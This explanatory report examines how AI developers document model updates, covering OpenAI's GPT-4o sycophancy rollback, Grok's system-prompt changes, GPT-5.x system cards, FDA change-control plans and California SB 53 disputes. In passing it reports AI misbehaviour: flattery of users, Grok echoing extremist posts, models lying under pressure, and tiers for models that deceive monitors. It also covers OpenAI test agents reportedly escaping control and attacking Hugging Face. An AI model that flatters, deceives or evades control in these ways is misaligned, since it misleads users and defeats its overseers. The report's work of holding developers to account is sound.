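| Tests run | Automated tests, expert checks, safety tests and an A/B test |
| Test missing | Sycophancy |
| Objections | Some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off |
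| Way back | The previous version, restored in about 24 hours |

Most of this information existed before 24 April, so OpenAI could have written the record before the launch. Someone filling in the row for missing tests might have asked why it was blank. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle", did not announce it in advance, and admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. It described its safety testing in public system cards only for "big new launches". OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so much of what users encountered in April 2025 had been introduced after the original launch.

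OpenAI promised to formally treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception, hallucination, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These are sensible remedies for what went wrong, but the company did not say who could block a launch or how outsiders would find out if someone did.

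### Grok's published prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a simpler failure the following month. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, which told Grok how to answer on a political topic. Whoever did it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock and extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

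GitHub stores each published version of Grok's system prompt with its date, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. This provides a change record for one part of the system, though it usually doesn't show why a change was made, who approved it or how it was tested. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Outsiders could then see from the record that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and that the company then deleted that instruction.

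But the published prompt was only part of the explanation. xAI later said that an update to other code in the system had, for 16 hours, made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts. Someone who watched only the GitHub page would have missed that update. Outsiders also can't confirm that the prompt on GitHub is the one Grok uses, so they depend on xAI to publish every edit, even embarrassing ones.

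### OpenAI's addenda since GPT-5

OpenAI now often documents a changed model in an addendum, a short supplement to an earlier system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is four pages long and bears the date 12 November 2025. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which it describes as largely the same, and prints new test scores. The tables give separate columns to two versions of GPT-5 Instant, labelled "aug15" and "oct3", so readers can follow the model through a change that did not alter its public name. These are the shares of answers without disallowed content on four of the tests:

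| Test | GPT-5 Instant, "aug15" | GPT-5 Instant, "oct3" | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The mental health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI called the six-point drop from the October version "slight", but the share of bad answers about doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. On emotional reliance, it roughly quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are hard, so the rates in ordinary use are far lower. It did not give the number of conversations in each test, so readers cannot judge how much of the change is due to chance.

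OpenAI kept part of its promise with GPT-5.1. It had made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard testing before release, and it disclosed where the new models were worse. It had also reported sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 card that August, but the GPT-5.1 addendum has none. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational" than its predecessor, and a change of that kind is a good reason to repeat the test. The company may have run it without publishing the result.

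OpenAI also doesn't explain in the addendum what it changed in training or who approved the release. For two severe risks, hacking and AI that improves itself, it relied on "near-final checkpoints" and gave no scores. It wrote only that the models had no plausible chance of reaching its threshold for high risk. That may well be right, but readers can't tell how close to final those checkpoints were.

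Repeated addenda also spread safety information across several documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after the GPT-5.1 addendum, and referred to that addendum and the original GPT-5 system card for its safeguards. By then, a customer who wanted to know how OpenAI protected the current model had to read all three documents and work out which parts still applied.

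### What readers can trace for GPT-5.6

In 2026 OpenAI began to date some changes to its system cards. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) notes that on 24 April it added information about safeguards for programmers who use the model through its API. For the next model, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners had access, and promised an updated card at general release. It published that card 13 days later, on 9 July.

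Comparing the two cards shows some of what OpenAI did between them. Near the top of the July card, OpenAI added that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones and may get in the way of harmless users. The web version has a "Change log" heading, and OpenAI marks a passage on automated attacks in the body text as added on 3 August. OpenAI also issued the July card as a PDF with its date on the cover, so readers can check the web page against it for undated edits.

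The date on a note is when OpenAI changed the card, which may not be when it changed the model. The 3 August passage describes a new way of testing the model, but someone who uses GPT-5.6 in a product would also want to know whether OpenAI had adjusted its filters that week.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 August the company put new models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its programming tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July models of the same names. The card distinguishes the versions by month. A researcher who reports a fault in "GPT-5.6 Sol" without saying where they used it could therefore be describing either model.

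Scores are also hard to compare over time. In the November 2025 addendum, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 93.0 per cent on a test of violent content. In the July 2026 card, it scored 80.0 per cent on the same test, which OpenAI had renamed "gore". Its score on requests for help with non-violent crimes rose from 86.0 to 99.0 per cent. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different cards, because it updates its older models and changes its test questions and grading. The warning is fair, but nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5.1 Thinking got worse at avoiding gore or only faced a harder test. OpenAI could settle this by naming the exact version of the model and the test beside each score.

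The August card also describes a decision like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI did not see this decline in its trials with real users, so it released the model and promised to investigate why the results differed. This was a better decision than the one in 2025 because OpenAI had tested for the specific harm and published the bad result.

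Trials with real users are still a weak way to rule out a rare harm. OpenAI estimated in the July card that about 0.02 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, or two in every 10,000, would break its rules on mental health. If the true rate were double that, a trial of 10,000 answers would still show two or fewer violations about a quarter of the time. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.1 addendum that its small trials have wide margins of error for such rare events.

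### Planning changes before they happen

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement works better for devices such as hip implants than for software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. Congress therefore wrote the "predetermined change control plan" into law in December 2022. A manufacturer describes its future changes in this plan when it applies for approval, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the normal rules.

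In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and send out the update, and what results the new version must achieve. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

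Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and it wants the software to work with more brands of X-ray machine. Its plan might include the following:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the software on images from two more brands of machine; no new diseases and no new kinds of patient |
| Modification protocol | Test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data; the software must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
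| Impact assessment | More hospitals can use the software; it may get worse on the old machines, so the company retests those too |

The company now uses the test set to determine whether it can release the update. Suppose the retrained software finds 372 of 400 collapsed lungs, or 93 per cent. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the lower end is 90.5 per cent and the update passes. If the company had tested only 100 cases and found 93, the margin would be 5 points and the lower end 88 per cent. The update would fail even though the detection rate was the same, and the company would have to keep the old version until it had collected more images. Because the company chose the limit before it saw the result, it can't lower the limit to make the update pass. If it wants the software to detect broken ribs as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

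Manufacturers were using advance plans before Congress wrote them into law. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, and its manufacturer used such a plan for future changes. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025 but did not mark the ones with a plan, so counting them means searching the individual clearance letters. At least 521 of the entries, or 42 per cent, were already on the list in October 2022, before Congress acted. The share with a plan is probably far below the remaining 58 per cent, since plans are optional and the final guidance was only seven months old in July 2025.

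### Whether the method suits general-purpose models

The maker of a chest X-ray program can test it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes, because the program does only one task. People use ChatGPT to write code, settle arguments and talk about their marriages, so no test set can represent its use as well as 400 X-rays can represent the X-ray program's. Developers also can't always predict what further training will do, which makes it hard to describe a modification and its effects in advance. The FDA can reject a device maker's weak plan, but an AI developer that writes its own plan can also rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

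These are obstacles, but the GPT-4o update was a predictable kind of change. OpenAI had made a series of similar updates and often experimented with reward signals, and its staff had discussed sycophancy. A plan that listed "new reward signal" as a type of change could have required a sycophancy test each time. The FDA's demand to assess all the changes together also addresses the fault that OpenAI described, since each part of the update had looked good alone.

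For a general-purpose model, the plan should start from the behaviour that must not get worse, because the developer can list that more easily than every change it might make. The company behind Heron, the invented chatbot, could decide in advance which tests to repeat and what result would stop the update:

| Change to Heron | What the company does before release |
|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Repeats the refusal and sycophancy tests; keeps the old wording if either score drops by more than two points |
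| Looser filter | Sends 300 dangerous requests; restores the old filter if any gets through |
| New reward signal | Repeats every behaviour test on the combined model; delays the update if an expert tester objects, until someone has tested the objection |
| A tool that lets Heron spend a user's money | Treats the change as outside the plan and writes a new system card |

The company would publish the plan with the first system card and add a dated entry after each change. Outsiders would then know which results to expect and could ask for any that were missing. The plan would not catch a harm that nobody had thought of, so the company would still need people to try each version without a script, as OpenAI's testers did. The plan also doesn't settle when a change is large enough to make a new model. California's SB 53 depends on a similar distinction because it requires a transparency report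 for a "substantially modified" frontier model.

### Drug trials that came years late

Any plan of this kind depends on the company doing the promised work after it has begun to sell the product, and drug companies have often done that work late. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 such approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and the worst was almost 12 years late. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some trials were late for good reasons, such as a shortage of suitable patients, but a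 company that is already selling its drug has little to gain from a trial that might show the drug doesn't work. Congress changed the rules that December, in the same act that created change control plans for devices. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. An AI developer could adopt the first of these rules by releasing a model with an unfinished test only if the test has already started.

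## California's SB 53 and the disputes over OpenAI's releases

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety report no later than the day of release. The law also requires the biggest companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but AI models do not need government approval before release in California. In 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with four releases, although OpenAI had published a system card for each.

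SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 is meant to implement their June 2025 report. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In the act, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

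### Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach the threshold.

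The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

In 2025 OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". SB 53 replaces that judgement with a training compute threshold, which is an improvement, but outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds it because developers seldom publish their training compute. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could also build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions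 every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The fuller duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a rich parent company can't avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
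| Publish a basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |
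| Pay penalties under SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, a smaller frontier developer has to publish a transparency report, but the act's penalty clause mentions only large developers.

### What the transparency report must contain

The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer can put all this in a system card or model card instead of a separate document.

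SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore leave GPT-4o's flattery out of a transparency report. Training data come under a separate California law, AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court.

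The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so the law allows no delay between releasing a model and publishing its report. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the act also defines deployment. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception for an "experimental" release, as Google might have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company that gave a model to all its free users would have trouble persuading a court that its primary purpose was evaluation.

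It is harder to say when an update becomes a "substantially modified version". The act does not define the term, and instead requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes a case where this matters. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

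When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model since the update. If so, users had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days before its model card came out, although the dates on the card suggest no delay. Google's explanation could be true, since a model can score much higher when it has more time to reason. But users got a system that did far better on the test than its predecessor, with no new document about its risks.

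A developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and the state can ask for it later. The permission to redact doesn't cover a developer that leaves out an awkward result without saying so.

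### Why the duty depends on the framework

A large developer must cover ten subjects in its framework, including how it sets risk thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The act requires the developer to describe its approach and then "comply with" it, but doesn't specify which tests to run or what score makes a model too dangerous.

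Suppose the invented chatbot Heron is above the computing threshold and its developer is large. Its system card still had open items but came out on release day, so it was on time. If the company had promised in its framework to complete the biological-weapons test before any release, it broke the law by releasing Heron with the test unfinished. If it had promised only to "consider biological risks", it probably didn't. The company should have summarised the jailbreak results from the spreadsheet if those tests were part of an assessment under its framework. It could publish the cybersecurity report with the working attacks removed, as long as it explained the gap. The out-of-date refusal figures might cause no legal trouble, because the act doesn't require a developer to name the checkpoint it tested.

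A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by making a precise promise than by making a vague one. It can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't explicitly require the company to publish the new version before acting on the change.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making them about their compliance with their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

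Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. Even the maximum of $1 million is small for these companies. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Delaying a launch by a day would cost it far more than the fine, though a lawsuit can also harm the company through bad publicity and the documents it makes public.

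### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, with a system card in the first week of February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

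The Midas Project said the "high" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model works against its developer's intentions. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put the required ones in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it had explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The two readings lead to different results in some cases:

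| OpenAI's finding about a model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber risk, no long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| High cyber risk, autonomy uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on how much proof OpenAI wants |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that loses track of its work after an hour has fewer chances to carry out a long plan against its developer than one that can work alone for a week. Safeguards against such plans take time and money, and OpenAI might reasonably reserve them for models that could succeed at them.

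However, OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Topping a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has passed OpenAI's threshold, but it makes a confident claim that the model hasn't passed harder to accept. GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore belong in the table's bottom row. OpenAI chose the weaker option, whereas Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when it was similarly uncertain about Claude Opus 4.

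OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it wasn't. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reached the same conclusion. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors, so it had an interest in a strict reading, though this doesn't mean Calvin misread the text.

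The Midas Project argued that if the wording really was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead clarified its own rule in the system card, when following the rule had become inconvenient. If the new wording amounted to a material change, OpenAI had to publish an amended framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

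The GPT-5.3-Codex card would have confused most readers. Gallagher reports that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought the safeguards were complete. It is easy to prove from the dates that a card was late, as xAI's was for Grok 4.5. To decide whether OpenAI's card was adequate, a court would have to interpret the framework, examine OpenAI's proxy tests and find out which safeguards were running.

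In July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI was applying the same misalignment safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By then OpenAI had adopted its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as its official framework under SB 53. The document sets out how the company assesses four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

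OpenAI uses three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no separate tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better there than tests beforehand. These are the tiers for loss of control, in simplified form:

| Tier | Skill | Ability to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
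| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's new complaint. OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group counted at least three violations. It emphasized loss of control most, because OpenAI had been warning the public about that danger.

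OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.

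For cyber offence, this is a fairly good answer. Tier 3 of the new framework describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a single high-level goal. That is close to the "critical" rating, so a reader who knows both documents can work out Astra's tier. OpenAI could have made this clear by adding one line.

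The answer is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. The framework does cover self-improving AI, which OpenAI counts as one source of loss of control, but a model could deceive its monitors or refuse to shut down without improving itself. Readers of the Astra card therefore had no published rating from which to infer a tier for this risk.

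Whether this broke the law depends partly on how firmly OpenAI had committed itself. Nolan and Forlini describe the framework as a promise to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers remain exploratory except for self-improvement. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI never promised a tier for every model. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That would be hard to do for Astra without at least a provisional view of its tier.

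Under SB 53, if OpenAI did assign Astra a loss-of-control tier, the card should have summarised it as a result of an assessment under the company's framework. If it didn't, it has to explain why a tier was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable public model. Because the card doesn't mention a tier, OpenAI may never have made the assessment, or may have made it and kept it private. A redaction would have shown that the assessment existed, because OpenAI would have had to acknowledge the redaction.

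OpenAI could have had an honest reason for leaving the tier out. Each tier combines skill with the ability to escape notice, and a model may not have both to the same degree. Suppose a model matches experts on week-long projects, but monitors catch it whenever it cheats. It belongs in Tier 2 for skill and Tier 1 for escaping notice. OpenAI could have said that in the card and stated how confident it was. Readers would have learned more from a provisional answer with reasons than from silence, and OpenAI could have defended that answer much more easily in court.

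The act doesn't say what counts as one violation. Three cards without tiers could count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. They could also count as nine, with a maximum of $9 million, if a missing tier counts separately in each of the three categories that have them.

The new framework also makes a complaint like the one in February less likely to succeed. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has pointed to the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, so it may now be able to break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law. Anthropic took a similar step before SB 53 came into force by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without tying binding safeguards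 to them.

Companies can reasonably say that they would stop making ambitious internal promises if every one were enforceable. A company with two frameworks can set higher goals in one and legal minimums in the other. But the attorney general can enforce only the minimums, even though the public hears about the goals.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In February the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over either of the Midas Project's complaints had become public by December 2026.

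In response to the Hugging Face attack, Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena by the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

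The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

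The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of that claim. The older laws offer broader remedies than SB 53, which provides only fines. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are smaller than those under SB 53, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

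SB 53 also covers the attack poorly. The models were still in testing, so no transparency report was due. The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. Without any of those, the attack would count only if the models had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked in August for the law to close this gap by requiring monitoring, during training and testing, for models that might break through another company's security.

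OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. But Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

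### What a state can check

If the complaint is accurate, even an attorney general with a subpoena has struggled to get safety records from OpenAI. An official can check without a subpoena when a company published a card and whether the card has a section on loss of control. But the official needs the test records, and someone who understands them, to check whether the results are right.

SB 53 helps somewhat with this. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their documents. If an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents reports a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A safety tester who knew that OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier and withheld it could report this. But the state has to wait for someone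 to come forward, because the act doesn't provide for routine inspections or audits.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Because the companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The report says California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. It adds that California has yet to decide how much detail frameworks should contain, which is the question raised by OpenAI's missing tiers. Several contributors have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic or California's Office of Emergency Services, so the report draws on people close to both the regulated companies and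 the state.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Gallagher agrees that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting the companies write them. She compares AI with accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight, and companies don't write the rules for their own audits.

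The two disputes support her position more than AEI's. SB 53 did make them possible, since without it the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise. But in both cases OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and nobody outside the company could settle the matter before the model went on sale. A modest set of common rules would have helped. For example, a state could require every system card to list each risk category in the developer's framework and give either a result or the reason there isn't one.

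New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could quickly find out whether the company had assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier. The disagreement over "in conjunction with" would be harder to resolve, because the auditor would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Gallagher also warns that a company can pass an audit easily if its framework contains few demanding requirements. California is creating a registry that should make qualified auditors easier to find, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one.

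## Grok 4 and Grok 4.5: late cards before and after the law

In July 2026 the Midas Project accused Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, known as xAI until that month, of releasing Grok 4.5 without the report that SB 53 requires. The group's complaints against OpenAI were about the contents of system cards published on time. The Grok 4.5 card is dated six days after the model's launch. A year earlier, before the law applied, the company had released Grok 4 without a model card and published one 42 days later. The company is also fighting a different California disclosure law in court, and a broad ruling in its favour could weaken SB 53.

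### Six weeks without a card for Grok 4

xAI was already late with its safety framework when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company published a draft in February and promised a final version by 10 May, but missed that deadline.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that releasing Grok 4 without a safety report was "reckless" and broke with the practice of other major developers. He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but his questions were fair, and xAI could have answered them in a page or two. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4,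 but he gave no results. xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would follow (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

Meanwhile, users found problems. Marks pointed to examples of Grok 4 looking up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI then changed the system prompt.

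The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for publication, but not the White House ones.

### What the August card showed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has seven pages of text and bears the date 20 August. xAI published its final safety framework at about the same time. The card includes these results:

| Test | Result for Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Answers to plainly criminal requests | 0% |
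| Malicious tasks carried out with software tools (AgentHarm) | 14% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% |
| Virology laboratory questions | 60% through the API and 71% on the web; human experts score 22.1% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 47% through the API and 44% on the web; human experts score 38.4% |

xAI called biology "the area of highest concern" and said it had put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Marks had asked whether the tests would call for extra safeguards, and by xAI's own account they did. If the company had the biology results on 9 July, as Hendrycks's statement suggests, it kept them from the public for six weeks. Anthropic had been in a similar position with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier and disclosed its doubts on release day.

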